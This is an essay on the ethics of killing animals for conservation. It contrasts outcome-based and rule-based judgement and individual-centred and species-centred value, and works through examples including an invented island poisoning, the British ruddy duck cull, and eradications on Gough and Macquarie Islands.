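# Killing animals for conservation: judging by outcomes and judging by rules

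## Killing animals for conservation and the two ways of judging it

Conservationists sometimes kill animals to protect a species, an ecosystem or other animals, and philosophers disagree about when, if ever, they may do so. A puzzle about hunting shows part of the difficulty. Someone who wants as little hunting as possible could achieve that by wiping out the hunted species, but almost nobody thinks they should.

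To work out what has gone wrong, we have to separate the question of whether to judge killing by its outcomes or by rules from the question of whether moral concern belongs to individual animals or to larger wholes such as species. People often treat these as one question.

### What conservationists kill, and why

Eradication means killing every member of a species in a given place. Conservationists usually target animals that people introduced, often by accident. Rats that came ashore from ships eat the eggs and chicks of seabirds that evolved without them, and on many islands conservationists have spread poisoned bait until no rats remained. They try to kill every rat because a few survivors can rebuild the population. New Zealand's government aims to remove introduced rats, stoats and possums from the whole country by 2050 under its Predator Free programme, one of the case studies in *Wildlife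 Ethics* (Palmer, Fischer and colleagues, 2023).

A cull is the deliberate killing of some animals in a population to reduce or control it. The standard example is deer. Where predators are scarce or absent, white-tailed deer in North America can outgrow their food supply. Many deer then go hungry or fall ill, and the herd damages habitat that other species depend on. The philosopher Gary Varner calls hunting designed to prevent this "therapeutic hunting", whether it is meant to protect the herd's welfare over generations, the health of the ecosystem, or both. Clare Palmer (2018), in *Conservation Strategies in a Changing Climate*, extends Varner's account to a harder case, the feral cats of Australia.

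Killing feral cats in Australia is an example of predator control, which means reducing the number of animals that eat a threatened species. The cats descend from household pets, live across 99.8 per cent of the country's land, and number between 2.1 and 6.3 million depending on drought and other factors. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, a conservation group, estimates that each cat kills 5 to 30 native animals a day. In 2015 the Australian government announced a plan to kill two million cats by 2020 to protect small marsupials such as the bilby and the numbat. Shooting and trapping are expensive over such distances, so the favoured method is bait laced with 1080, a toxin that occurs naturally in some Australian plants. Much of the native wildlife tolerates the toxin, but it kills cats, which appear to suffer for some hours before they die.

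When regulated hunting pays for protection, the animals killed need not threaten anything. A government or landowner sells a limited number of hunts and spends the money on guards or habitat. Namibia, for example, has sold permits to shoot individual black rhinoceroses and put the fees towards conservation. Huw Golledge, who heads an animal welfare charity and wrote the foreword to the book by Palmer and colleagues, counts the idea that trophy hunting can help a species among the field's counter-intuitive and "profoundly controversial" proposals.

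In all four cases, people kill animals now for a benefit they can only predict. People disagree about whether a good enough benefit would make the killing permissible, and about who or what has to benefit.

### Outcomes or rules

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. This leaves open what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up happiness or welfare. Others also care how fairly welfare is spread, and some count respect for rights as a good to maximize, a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) still classes as consequentialist. A consequentialist could equally put biodiversity first, as the review *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* (2025) points out. All these views hold that a good outcome gives everyone the same reason to bring it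 about, regardless of whose action produces it. A consequentialist counts a deer's death from a bullet and a deer's death from starvation in the same total, and counts the starvation as worse if it is slower and more painful.

A deontic constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act, such as killing, even when it would lead to a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that the restriction must not come from a special relationship, as a parent's duty to a child does. It protects strangers too, and those who believe in constraints against killing animals would say it protects deer.

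A constraint holds even when breaking it once would mean that people break it less often. Suppose poachers will shoot five elephants unless a ranger shoots one and hands over the tusks. A consequentialist who cares only about the number of elephants killed will tell the ranger to shoot. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing elephants will say that the ranger must not, even though five elephants will then be wrongfully killed instead of one. The consequentialist treats minimizing killings as a goal, whereas a constraint limits how anyone may pursue goals, including that one.

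Both positions face objections. Consequentialism seems to let a surgeon kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others, provided the killing has no other effects that matter. People who believe in constraints have to explain why keeping the ranger from doing wrong should matter more than the lives of four elephants. Some soften the view by adding a threshold, an amount of good at stake above which the constraint no longer applies, so that killing becomes permissible if it is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

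The puzzle about hunting depends on reading the objection to hunting as a goal, "make the total amount of hunting as small as possible", which extinction would seem to achieve. If the objection is instead a rule, "do not hunt", extinction achieves nothing the rule requires, and shooting the last herds would break it repeatedly. Consequentialists can also answer the puzzle, since almost none of them think hunting is the only bad thing.

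### Individuals or wholes

Individualism is the view that only individual beings matter morally in themselves. Holism is the view that species or ecosystems matter in themselves too. An individualist can still care a great deal about forests, but only for the sake of the creatures that live in them or the people who enjoy them.

Elizabeth Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which are not native and are driving some plant species to extinction. Environmentalists would sacrifice rabbits to save the plants. Someone who thinks that only animals with experiences have moral claims would find this perverse, because on that view plants have no claims to weigh against those of the rabbits. This disagreement does not depend on whether killing is judged by outcomes or by rules.

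The answers to the two questions can therefore combine in any way. Applied to a deer herd that is overgrazing a forest, they give four positions:

| | Individualism | Holism |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialism** | Cull if the animals affected will be better off overall, counting hunger and disease as well as bullets. | Cull if the forest community will be in better condition. |
| **Constraints** | Do not cull, even if more deer will starve, because each deer has a right that the hunters would violate. | Protect the forest, but only in ways that break no rule, for instance a rule against killing animals that can suffer. |

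The table shows why welfare-minded consequentialists and holists can both support the deer cull, though for unrelated reasons, while animal rights theorists oppose it. Palmer suggests that these consequentialists may disagree more deeply with rights theorists than with some holists, but she limits this claim to policy. The consequentialists and holists would disagree about the cull itself if it helped the forest but made life worse for its animals.

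Holism with constraints is probably the least familiar of the four. In one version, species are valuable, but nobody may poison sentient animals to save them. In another, nobody may deliberately drive a species to extinction, even to save two others. Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, leans towards the second version. He holds that deliberately destroying a species shows disrespect for the natural processes that made it.

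### Where the dispute came from

Holists trace their view to Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager. *The Land Ethic* (Leopold, 1949) begins with Odysseus hanging a dozen slave girls on his return from Troy, an act that raised no moral question at the time because the girls were property. Leopold argues that ethics has widened since then and that the next step is to include the land, by which he means soils, waters, plants and animals together. He judges an act by its effect on this whole, which he calls the biotic community. An act is right if it tends to protect the community's "integrity, stability, and beauty", and wrong if it tends to damage them.

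That reads like consequentialism about wholes, and most of his successors took it that way. Other passages sound more like rules. Leopold writes that birds should continue as a matter of "biotic right", whether or not they bring anyone economic advantage, and that no special interest has the right to exterminate predators for its own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) notes that he never worked these ideas into a systematic theory, which left later philosophers much to dispute. He also hunted enthusiastically for most of his life and saw no conflict between hunting and his ethics.

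In 1975 the philosopher Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, a book about the suffering of animals on farms and in laboratories, and many readers assumed that Singer's cause and Leopold's were the same. J. Baird Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) that they were different. Callicott described three sides in the debate: those who think only humans count, those who think every creature that can suffer counts, and followers of the land ethic. For this last group, killing a white-tailed deer in some districts might be morally required, not merely permitted, because the value of a single deer falls as the number of deer rises. Trapping beavers and removing their dams could be right if it kept a stream clear for its insects, fish and herons. Callicott added, teasingly, that anyone who really believed pain was the ultimate evil ought to regard the lynx and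 the cougar as murderers, whereas the land ethic values them as members of the community.

Callicott also came close to the puzzle about hunting. He imagined a world in which people accept that farming animals is wrong and stop breeding them. The livestock species would die out, and he saw "some irony" in a moral reform that destroys its beneficiaries while saving them. This need not trouble individualists, who hold that a species has no interest in continuing and that no cow suffers by never existing. The example counts against them only if the species matters in itself, which is what the two sides dispute.

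Callicott applied this reasoning to people too, suggesting that, allowing for differences of size, there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. Critics objected that if the good of the community justifies shooting surplus deer, it seems to justify shooting surplus people. Several philosophers treated this as a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim because it leads to an absurd conclusion. In 1983 Tom Regan, the leading defender of animal rights, called the view "environmental fascism", as quoted in *Ethical Theories and the Environment*. *Inherit the Wasteland* explains the complaint that such views license people to discount significant individual interests, and the rights that protect them, for the good of the biotic community. The objection is strong against holism combined with consequentialism. A holist who accepts a constraint against killing people can avoid it,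 but must then explain why the constraint protects people and not deer.

By 1984 the quarrel between animal liberationists and environmentalists looked permanent. "Animal liberationists cannot be environmentalists", wrote Mark Sagoff in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce*. He thought that environmentalists would sacrifice individual creatures to preserve ecosystems, and that liberationists would have to sacrifice ecosystems to protect individual creatures. But he also called the appeal to rights a variant on utilitarianism, and Palmer, following Varner, thinks his argument fails there. If we distinguish utilitarians from rights theorists, one of the two groups agrees with the environmentalists on the deer question.

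Working biologists reached a holist position independently. Michael Soulé (1985), in *What Is Conservation Biology?*, called the new field a "crisis discipline", like surgery in relation to physiology, in which people must act before they know all the facts. He gave it four ethical postulates: diversity of organisms is good, ecological complexity is good, evolution is good, and the diversity of life has value in itself. He admitted that nobody could test or prove the first. Soulé declined to move from regretting the extinction of a population to regretting the suffering and early death of its members, though he wrote that this step may seem logical. Conservation protects natural processes, and evolution could not proceed without hunger, disease and predation. He wanted conservation and animal welfare to stay politically separate, and he named culling and eradication among the "extraordinary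 practices" that reserves would need.

Soulé's postulates are much clearer about individuals and wholes than about outcomes and rules. They list things that are good but do not settle what anyone may do to an animal to get more of them, so a biologist could accept all four and still refuse to poison cats.

Later work tried to reconcile animal liberation with environmental ethics. Callicott (1988) gave *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* the subtitle "Back Together Again". Dale Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, argued that the theory of value behind animal liberation is consistent with strong environmental commitments. In a reply to Jamieson, Callicott repudiated many of his own 1980 conclusions, explaining that he had separated the two causes so sharply because people kept confusing them. Anderson holds that the welfare, rights and environmental views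 have each found something of real value, but that none has produced a principle of action that does justice to all the values at stake. Her position seems fair to the intuitions on every side, but it gives a wildlife manager less guidance than any of the three theories would.

The argument revived in the 2010s with compassionate conservation, a movement that opposes routine harm to individual animals for the sake of species or ecosystems. Its advocates mostly appealed to duties, virtues and the moral standing of sentient individuals. *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* recounts how defenders of lethal control replied with consequentialist arguments that gave moral weight to life more broadly or to whole ecosystems. The two camps thus disagreed about both how to judge killing and what has moral standing, which helps explain why each found the other's case so easy to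 dismiss.

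## How a consequentialist weighs a cull

A consequentialist judges a cull by comparing its outcomes with those of everything else the managers could do. The comparison has several steps, and two people who disagree about a cull may disagree about only one of them.

### The steps of the comparison

The managers start by listing their options, which usually include more than shooting and poisoning. For a crowded herd of grazing animals, *Compassionate versus consequentialist conservation* (Hampton, Warburton and Sandøe, 2019) lists fertility control, fencing, domestication and moving animals elsewhere alongside shooting. The managers should also list doing nothing, because a consequentialist judges a decision to leave animals alone by its results too.

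The managers then need a counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the cull, because a cull gets credit only for the difference it makes. Today's conditions don't predict this well. A herd that looks healthy in spring may be about to starve, and a seabird colony may be about to recover for reasons unrelated to rats.

Next they predict what each option would do to every animal it affects over a stated period. The length of the period matters a great deal because the killing comes first and the benefits arrive over years. To avoid overlooking victims, Hampton and colleagues use a checklist by the animal welfare researchers Fraser and MacRae. It covers four ways people harm animals: keeping them captive, hurting them deliberately, hurting them directly without meaning to (a deer caught in a fence), and disturbing the ecosystems they live in. Starvation in a herd that grew too large because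 people changed its surroundings is easier to miss than a shooting, and Hampton and colleagues think opponents of culling give such harms too little weight.

After the results of each option are predicted, someone has to decide how bad a death is compared with a day of pain or the loss of a species. Ecology can't answer that question. To allow for uncertainty, the managers multiply the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, then add the products to get the option's expected value. The right option is the one with the highest expected value.

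Many consequentialists do not want people to run this calculation every time they act. John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish the criterion for right action from the procedure people should use to decide what to do. They accept classical utilitarianism as the criterion, but recommend that most people pursue the best expected result only within limits such as respect for rights, because people lack information and are prone to bias. They allow rare exceptions, such as killing one person when nothing else would save a million. A wildlife agency could reason the same way and turn down any cull expected to bring only a slim gain, especially if the people making the estimates already want the cull to go ahead.

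### An invented island

The island in this example and all its numbers are invented. Mice arrived there on ships and now kill 20,000 seabird chicks a year. The managers could spread poisoned bait over the whole island, which would kill 100,000 mice and 2,000 other birds that eat the bait or the dead mice. This has an 85% chance of removing the mice for good. If it fails, a few mice survive and breed, and chicks keep dying at the same rate. For simplicity, the poison kills 102,000 animals whether or not it succeeds.

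The managers could instead put a mouse-proof fence around a tenth of the colony, which would save 2,000 chicks a year and kill nothing. They decide to compare results over 50 years.

| Option | Animals killed | Chick deaths prevented | Net deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence a tenth of the colony | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Poison, if it works | 102,000 | 1,000,000 | 898,000 |
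| Poison, if it fails | 102,000 | 0 | −102,000 |
| Poison, expected result | 102,000 | 850,000 | 748,000 |

The expected result in the last row is 85% of a million chicks, less the 102,000 animals killed. The plan would match doing nothing at about a 10% chance of success, so the managers could greatly overestimate their odds and still be right to poison. To match the fence, which saves some chicks without killing any animals, the poison needs about a 20% chance of success.

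Some analysts would discount later benefits. At 3% a year, a chick saved next year counts as 1/1.03 of a chick saved now, and one saved in the fiftieth year counts as about 0.23. The fifty yearly weights add up to about 25.7, so the million chicks count as about 515,000. Taking 85% of that and subtracting the number killed leaves a net of about 335,000, and the break-even chance rises to about 20%.

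A chick's death in 40 years' time seems to matter as much as one today, and many philosophers reject discounting for that reason. But mice might come back on a ship, and if the chance of that is 3% each year, the net benefit is about 328,000 even without discounting. Managers would do better to include the risk of reinvasion in the forecast than to discount, because other people can then check it against the record of real eradications.

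### What the total leaves out

The figure of 748,000 counts all deaths equally, however painful. The plan prevents about eight chick deaths for every animal it poisons, so it also reduces total suffering unless a poisoned animal suffers more than about eight times as much as a chick that mice attack. That might happen if the poison is slow and the chicks die quickly, but probably not if the chicks also die slowly.

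The total also assumes that every chick saved from mice survives, but many young seabirds die of hunger or in storms before they breed. If six in ten of the rescued chicks would die young anyway, the expected benefit falls from 850,000 to 340,000 and the net to 238,000. The net reaches zero when 88 in 100 would die anyway. Since every chick dies eventually, it might be better to count years of life gained. This would help the case for poisoning, because a mouse loses some months of life, while a seabird that survives its first years may live for decades.

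The largest omission is the mice that are never born. If the population replaces itself once a year, successful poisoning prevents 100,000 mouse births each year, or five million over the 50 years. Allowing for the chance of failure, the expected number is 4.25 million, five times the number of chicks saved.

Someone who only wants as few deaths as possible would have to count this as a huge success, because mice that are never born don't die. By the same reasoning, removing every animal from the island would be better still. This is how "minimise hunting" leads to "eliminate the hunted species", and it suggests that the number of deaths is the wrong thing to minimise.

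Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is the only goal, or has priority over adding happiness. They would ask how much hunger, cold and disease those 4.25 million mice would have suffered had they lived, and would probably support the poisoning. But rescued chicks grow up, suffer and eat large numbers of fish, so negative utilitarians might also prefer an island without seabirds. John and Sebo discuss the general worry that consequentialists must favour fewer wild animals if wild lives are mostly bad. They think this worry is weaker than it looks because the decision procedure they recommend conflicts with hostility to conservation, and they conclude that consequentialists have a stronger case for protecting wild habitat than many philosophers suppose.

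On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including that of animals not yet born. Whether to poison the mice then depends on whether a mouse's life is good or bad for the mouse. If it is good, the plan gives up five mouse lives for each chick it saves, and poisoning is worthwhile only if a rescued seabird's life contains more than five times the welfare of a mouse's. This ignores the pain of the poisoning and any chicks the rescued birds go on to raise. If mouse lives are bad, preventing them is a further benefit. Nobody knows how to measure the welfare of a wild mouse well enough to settle this.

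Someone who values only the survival of species can ignore nearly all these numbers. If the seabird breeds nowhere else and the colony is shrinking, the managers should poison the mice, which are common in other places. If the seabird is thriving on a dozen other islands, saving 850,000 chicks achieves almost nothing this person cares about.

Two consequentialists can therefore accept the same forecast and reach opposite decisions about the mice, because they may differ on what makes an outcome good.

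### Shooting overabundant herbivores

Hampton and colleagues do say what they value. They want the best outcome for animal welfare that is compatible with conservation goals, and they apply this to kangaroos, deer and other grazing animals that have become too numerous because of changes people made. They argue that in many cases professionals should shoot the surplus animals where they live and people should eat the meat. They claim six advantages for this:

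1. The animals that die suffer only very briefly.
2. The remaining animals keep the good things in their lives, such as raising young.
3. The herd avoids overcrowding and starvation.
4. Other species do not lose food and shelter to the herd.
5. The meat replaces some meat from farm animals, so farmers raise fewer of them.
6. The method costs little, which leaves money for other conservation and welfare work.

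There is good evidence that animals suffer only briefly when the shooters are skilled. In five assessments of kangaroo culls in Australia, between 95% and 99% of the animals lost consciousness at once, and the shooters wounded at most 0.6% without killing them. Hampton and colleagues exclude shotguns, archery and similar recreational hunting, so these figures are not evidence about an ordinary deer season. They also acknowledge that shooting can orphan dependent young, and they propose killing the young as well, which a consequentialist can accept more easily than most people.

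Shooting also cost less. One programme for kangaroos near towns spent 36 Australian dollars per animal on shooting them and using the carcasses, while another spent 104 to 184 dollars per animal on fertility control and relocation. The benefit from replacing farmed meat is smaller because, as Hampton and colleagues acknowledge, few people in rich countries live near a supply of wild herbivores.

Any method that shrinks the herd will prevent starvation and protect other species. For these purposes, shooting's only advantage is speed, which can matter. Researchers estimated that fertility control would take five to ten years to reduce a koala population, because adult females live so long, and the koalas would go hungry in the meantime.

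Hampton and colleagues' argument is weakest in its treatment of death. For simplicity, they assume that killing an animal painlessly does not harm its welfare. Yet they count the loss of mating as a harm of fertility control, and a doe killed by a marksman loses that along with every other experience she would have had. They reply that the argument would survive if death did count as a loss, because the better lives of the surviving animals could make up for it. This is plausible for a starving herd, where the dead animals had little to look forward to, but much less plausible for well-fed suburban deer that a town shoots to reduce road accidents.

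They also take the conservation goal as given and look for the kindest way to reach it, so their argument cannot show that the herd ought to be smaller. They accept that the best choice will sometimes be a non-lethal method or no intervention, and ask only that nobody rule out any option in advance.

Gamborg, Sandøe and Palmer (2020), in *Ethical management of wildlife. Lethal versus nonlethal control of white-tailed deer*, compare hunting with fertility control under three values: treating deer humanely, not killing them, and letting them live a natural life. They show that the preferred method depends on which value one starts from, even if one considers only the deer.

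### The ruddy duck

All the culls discussed so far arguably helped some individual animals, but killing Britain's ruddy ducks had almost no such benefit.

The ruddy duck is North American. In 1948 a wildfowl collection at Slimbridge in England imported four males and three females, and about 90 of their descendants escaped between 1953 and 1973, according to Muñoz-Fuentes, Green and Negro's *Genetic studies facilitated management decisions on the invasion of the ruddy duck*. By 2000 there were nearly 6,000 in Britain. Some reached Spain, where observers recorded the first hybrids between ruddy ducks and white-headed ducks in 1991. The white-headed duck is globally endangered, and its Spanish population had fallen to 22 birds in the 1970s. The hybrids can breed, so conservationists feared that the white-headed duck would gradually disappear into a mixed population.

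British agencies responded by shooting ruddy ducks. They also tried trapping the birds and coating their eggs with oil, but found shooting most effective. Henderson's *UK Ruddy Duck Eradication Programme* (2013) lists 134 birds killed in the first trials, 5,065 between 1999 and 2005, and more than 7,300 from 2005 to mid-2013. The total, about 12,500, is more than twice the peak population because the survivors kept breeding. Between 1999 and 2005 the agencies killed 700 to 900 birds a year and the population declined only slightly, according to Espèces exotiques envahissantes' *Programme d’éradication de l’Érismature rousse au Royaume-Uni* (2023). A faster cull would probably have killed fewer ducks. The eradication programme that began in 2005 had a budget of £3.3 million.

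By 2023 about 15 ruddy ducks were left in Britain and no more than 200 in Europe, according to the Wildfowl & Wetlands Trust's *Eradication of the Ruddy Duck Oxyura jamaicensis in the Western Palaearctic* (2023).

The cull looks terrible if we count only its effects on individuals. Ruddy ducks do not kill white-headed ducks, and a white-headed duck that mates with one is no worse off. Some hybrid females may be infertile, but there is no sign that hybrids have worse lives. The two species do compete for food, and Smithsonian magazine's *Spain’s White-Headed Ducks Have a Signature Color Right in the Name* (2026) reports that ruddy males outcompete native males for mates. These harms are small compared with shooting 12,500 ducks. The cull prevented hardly any deaths or suffering, and killed thousands of ducks whose lives were probably no worse than those of other ducks. Human enjoyment does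 not clearly favour it either, since many British birdwatchers liked having ruddy ducks and some opposed the programme.

A consequentialist can defend the ruddy duck cull only by giving weight to the remaining consideration, the survival of the white-headed duck "as a separate species", in the words of the Non-Native Species Secretariat's *Ruddy Duck Project*, a British government page.

Even then, it is hard to say what would have happened without the cull. The white-headed duck's recovery from 22 birds began with a hunting ban and wetland protection, before anyone had recorded a ruddy duck in Spain. Spanish teams shot 31 hybrids in 1992 and 1993, and afterwards observers never recorded more than six in a year, although Britain's ruddy duck population was still growing. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues report finding no ruddy duck genes in 63 Spanish white-headed ducks. Shooting in Spain alone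 had therefore kept interbreeding under control for some years.

The British cull was expected to cut off the supply of ruddy ducks to Spain, so that Spain would not have to keep shooting them indefinitely and they would not spread east to the white-headed ducks of Turkey and beyond. The results fit that prediction. Arrivals in Spain fell from 21 birds in 2003 to two sightings in 2010–2011, and Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues report no hybrids there after 2008. Spain now has about 2,500 white-headed ducks, although the species is still declining worldwide.

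Suppose, for illustration, that the cull lowered the chance of losing the white-headed duck by ten percentage points. Someone who approves of the cull must then believe that the survival of the species is worth at least as much as the lives of about 125,000 ruddy ducks. If the cull lowered the chance by only one point, the figure is about 1.25 million.

### What could give a species value

Many conservationists would accept a trade-off like that, but it is hard to say what justifies it. *What is the value of a species?*, an essay by a former conservation researcher, goes through the usual answers and finds none sufficient.

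Some species are useful to people as food, timber or medicine, or because they help to store carbon. That is a good reason to protect them, but many threatened species have no known use. A better version of the argument is that nobody can tell in advance which species will turn out to matter, so it is prudent to keep them all. The essay accepts that this justifies a great deal of conservation spending. But on this argument a species is valuable as insurance, and a consequentialist would have to estimate how much insurance one species of duck provides and weigh that against the lives of thousands of other ducks.

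Another possible reason for a cull is beauty. People admire the white-headed duck, and they would admire it less often if it became rarer. But if beauty matters because people enjoy it, then the enjoyment people took in ruddy ducks counts too. The author also doubts that the beauty of a group of plants could outweigh the lives of the deer killed to protect them.

Rarity adds no value by itself. A crow suffers just as much when crows are common. The essay compares a rare bird with a rare disease. We feel lucky to see the bird and unlucky to catch the disease, so rarity only strengthens whatever value, good or bad, was already there.

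A species may have interests of its own, though individualists deny this. The individualist organisation Animal Ethics applies this view to the white-headed duck and the ruddy duck. It holds that trying to preserve a species is harmless unless it involves hurting individuals.

Rolston, in *Duties to Endangered Species*, is the best-known opponent of that conclusion. He notes that few people doubt we have duties concerning endangered species, since losing them can hurt other people, but he defends duties to the species themselves. He sees a species as a line of descent that has kept its form for millions of years while individual animals come and go, so ending the line destroys more than the last few animals. But individualists can accept these facts about lines of descent and still ask why a line should matter if nothing in it feels the loss.

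Interbreeding also complicates the ruddy duck case, because it would have mixed the white-headed duck's genes with the ruddy duck's rather than wiped them out. Rohwer and Marris, whose argument *Nature's Legacy* (2015) discusses, hold that we have a duty to keep a species' genes unmixed only when doing so serves another duty, such as preserving the diversity of species. If they are right, a defender of the cull has to show that the world would be worse with one fewer kind of duck.

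The most promising argument for this appeals to variety. In reply to the essay, several readers argued that a world with many ways of living is better than a world with few, even if total happiness is the same. This fits easily into consequentialism, since outcomes can have more or less variety. It also gives some guidance on how much each species matters. One reader suggested valuing species in proportion to how different they are from each other. The white-headed duck would do fairly well on that measure, because it is the only member of its subfamily native to Europe, North Africa and northern Asia and has been separate from the ruddy duck for several million years.

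One objection to the variety argument is that if variety is good, we ought to breed new species, and perhaps not mind whether we save an old species or create a new one. Few conservationists believe that. One answer is that extinction is permanent, and nobody can yet make anything as distinctive as a species with millions of years of separate history. This explains why saving a species is usually better than creating one, but it makes that preference depend on the limits of our technology. The variety argument also needs a scale for comparing distinct species with individual lives, and nobody has found a way to derive one. A consequentialist who accepts the argument still has to decide whether the white-headed duck is worth 125,000 ruddy ducks or only 1,000.

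Other readers argued that people owe endangered species something because people endangered them. The author found this appealing but doubted that it shows a species is valuable in itself, since the victims may be the individual animals whose habitat people cleared. The argument is also awkward for a consequentialist, because if we owe more to a species that hunters nearly destroyed than to one that declined naturally, then the cause of the decline matters as well as the outcome. A similar argument could apply to the ruddy ducks, since people brought them to Britain.

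## Whether killing brings the predicted long-run outcome

A consequentialist who approves a cull relies on a forecast. Such forecasts can be checked against more than a century of results from island eradications, which are mostly encouraging. But there is very little evidence on whether killing some members of a species protects the rest.

Managers who plan an eradication predict that they will kill every animal of the target species and that other species will then recover. They may kill them all and still see no recovery. Other species can also recover, at least for a while, when some of the targeted animals survive, as happened on Gough Island.

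### How often eradication works

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled the reported attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from islands before 2020. They found 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, with a success rate of 88%. That rate excludes 167 attempts after which the species reinvaded. Excluding them makes sense for judging the method, but for judging long-run results it matters less whether an island's rats descend from survivors or arrived later. The last column of this table counts reinvasions as failures.

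| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate | Rate if reinvasion counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Hoofed animals, mostly goats | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| All species | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

The last column understates the benefit, since native animals may have had some years without rats before the rats came back. Both columns may overstate success, though, because people report failures less often than successes, as Spatz and colleagues acknowledge.

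The success rate for mice is lower than the 85% assumed for the invented island, but far above the 10% or 20% at which that plan broke even. Doubts about what happens after the killing matter more.

Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, used publications, databases and expert interviews to look for lasting changes in the numbers or range of native animals after eradications. They found that 236 native species had benefited from 251 eradications on 181 islands, and seven had declined. More than two-thirds of the species that benefited were birds. As a direct result of eradications, four threatened species, including the island fox of California, moved to a safer category on the Red List, the international register of extinction risk, and none moved to a worse one.

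Poison kills native animals too, but their populations usually recover. On Hawadax Island in Alaska, 320 glaucous-winged gulls died after eating rat bait or poisoned rats. Jones and colleagues report that counts of gulls and their nests rose at least tenfold within a year of the eradication. They found only eight populations that had not recovered 3 to 17 years after an eradication, and they expect four of those to recover eventually.

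This is strong evidence that eradication can help native species, but weaker evidence about how often it does. People had attempted eradications on more than 700 islands by then, and on most of them nobody measured the results well. Jones and colleagues suspect they missed many benefits. They list 107 highly threatened species that probably benefited from the removal of invasive mammals from islands where they breed, but only about a fifth had a documented benefit. Poor monitoring could also hide disappointing results. In about four in ten of the populations that benefited, people also had to bring animals to the island, so killing the invaders was only one step.

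Jones and colleagues counted species and populations, so their results do not show how much the poisoned rats suffered or how well the extra seabirds live.

### Gough Island

Gough is a volcanic island of 6,500 hectares in the South Atlantic, where introduced house mice eat seabird eggs and chicks and, more recently, some adult birds. The Gough Island Restoration Programme, the project to remove the mice, claimed in *Mouse found on Gough* (2021) that the island was losing more than two million eggs and chicks a year. Between June and August 2021, helicopters spread bait containing brodifacoum, a slow-acting poison that stops blood from clotting. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, led the operation.

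The organisers worried that the poison would also kill two land birds found nowhere else. They held 84 Gough moorhens and 100 Gough buntings in captivity while the bait was on the ground, according to *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation*. The buntings have done well since. The moorhens were harder to track, so the team set up more cameras, which by early 2024 had filmed a pair with two chicks.

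In December 2021, three months after the operational team had left, a camera recorded a live mouse. Within months the mice were increasing quickly.

Yet the seabirds bred unusually well that year. The RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island* reports that 82% of breeding attempts by MacGillivray's prion, a small and critically endangered seabird, succeeded in 2022, against an average of 6% with mice. *Breeding birds & multiplying mice* (Callender, 2023) records that Tristan albatrosses raised 1,186 chicks from 1,570 pairs, a success rate of 75.5%. At the 2001 to 2021 average of 30.2%, they would have raised about 474, so the failed eradication gave them roughly 700 extra chicks in one season.

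The improvement lasted longer than the team had feared. The Gough Island Restoration Programme's *Island Restoration News* (2024) reports that the prions' breeding success was 62.9% in the second season and an estimated 82% or so in the third, when bad weather cut monitoring short. By April 2024 the team had found evidence of mice attacking only one prion chick and a couple of albatross chicks. The RSPB attributes this to mice preferring seeds, plants and insects, and turning to seabirds when there isn't enough of that food for all of them.

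A failed poisoning achieved nothing on the invented island, but on Gough it brought at least three good breeding seasons. That only somewhat improves the expected result of trying, because the benefit fades as the mice return. The RSPB also intends to try again, which would mean killing a second generation of mice for the result that killing the first was supposed to bring.

It is still unclear why some mice survived. An independent panel thought the most likely causes were that the team had spread too little bait and that moorhens, slugs and other animals had eaten much of it. Genetic tests suggest that the mice now on the southern half of the island descend from very few survivors, so the project may have come close to success, but nobody has sampled the mice in the north. Two of the mice tested carried surprisingly large amounts of the poison. They may have been about to die or unusually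 tolerant of it. If survivors have passed on such tolerance, the second attempt will be harder.

For about fifteen years from 2007, nearly every attempt to remove mice from an island succeeded, according to *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024). Attempts then failed on Gough and, in 2023, on Midway Atoll in the Pacific. Eradication specialists who met to compare the two failures found no single cause. The islands differ in climate, terrain and wildlife, but on both of them mice had learned to eat seabirds. The specialists suspect that some of these mice may have preferred birds to grain-based bait.

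If they are right, the worldwide success rate is a poor guide where the argument for poisoning mice is strongest. Those are the places where mice eat endangered birds, and poison may be least likely to reach every mouse there. Two failures are too few to establish this, but they are a good reason not to apply the worldwide rate to an island like Gough.

Mice were still on the island in May 2026, according to *A review of land-based threats to pelagic seabirds in the Atlantic Ocean*, published by the secretariat of ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels.

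### Macquarie Island

Managers on Gough failed to kill every mouse. Managers on Macquarie, an Australian island in the Southern Ocean, killed every cat, but problems followed.

People brought cats to Macquarie Island around 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* describes what happened next. By 1960 rabbits were badly damaging the native vegetation. In 1978 managers released the Myxoma virus, which causes a fatal disease in rabbits. The rabbit population eventually fell from about 130,000 to about 20,000, and the plants largely recovered. But cats that had been eating rabbits now ate more seabirds. Managers began killing the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose rapidly, and the rabbits stripped the vegetation from large areas of the island.

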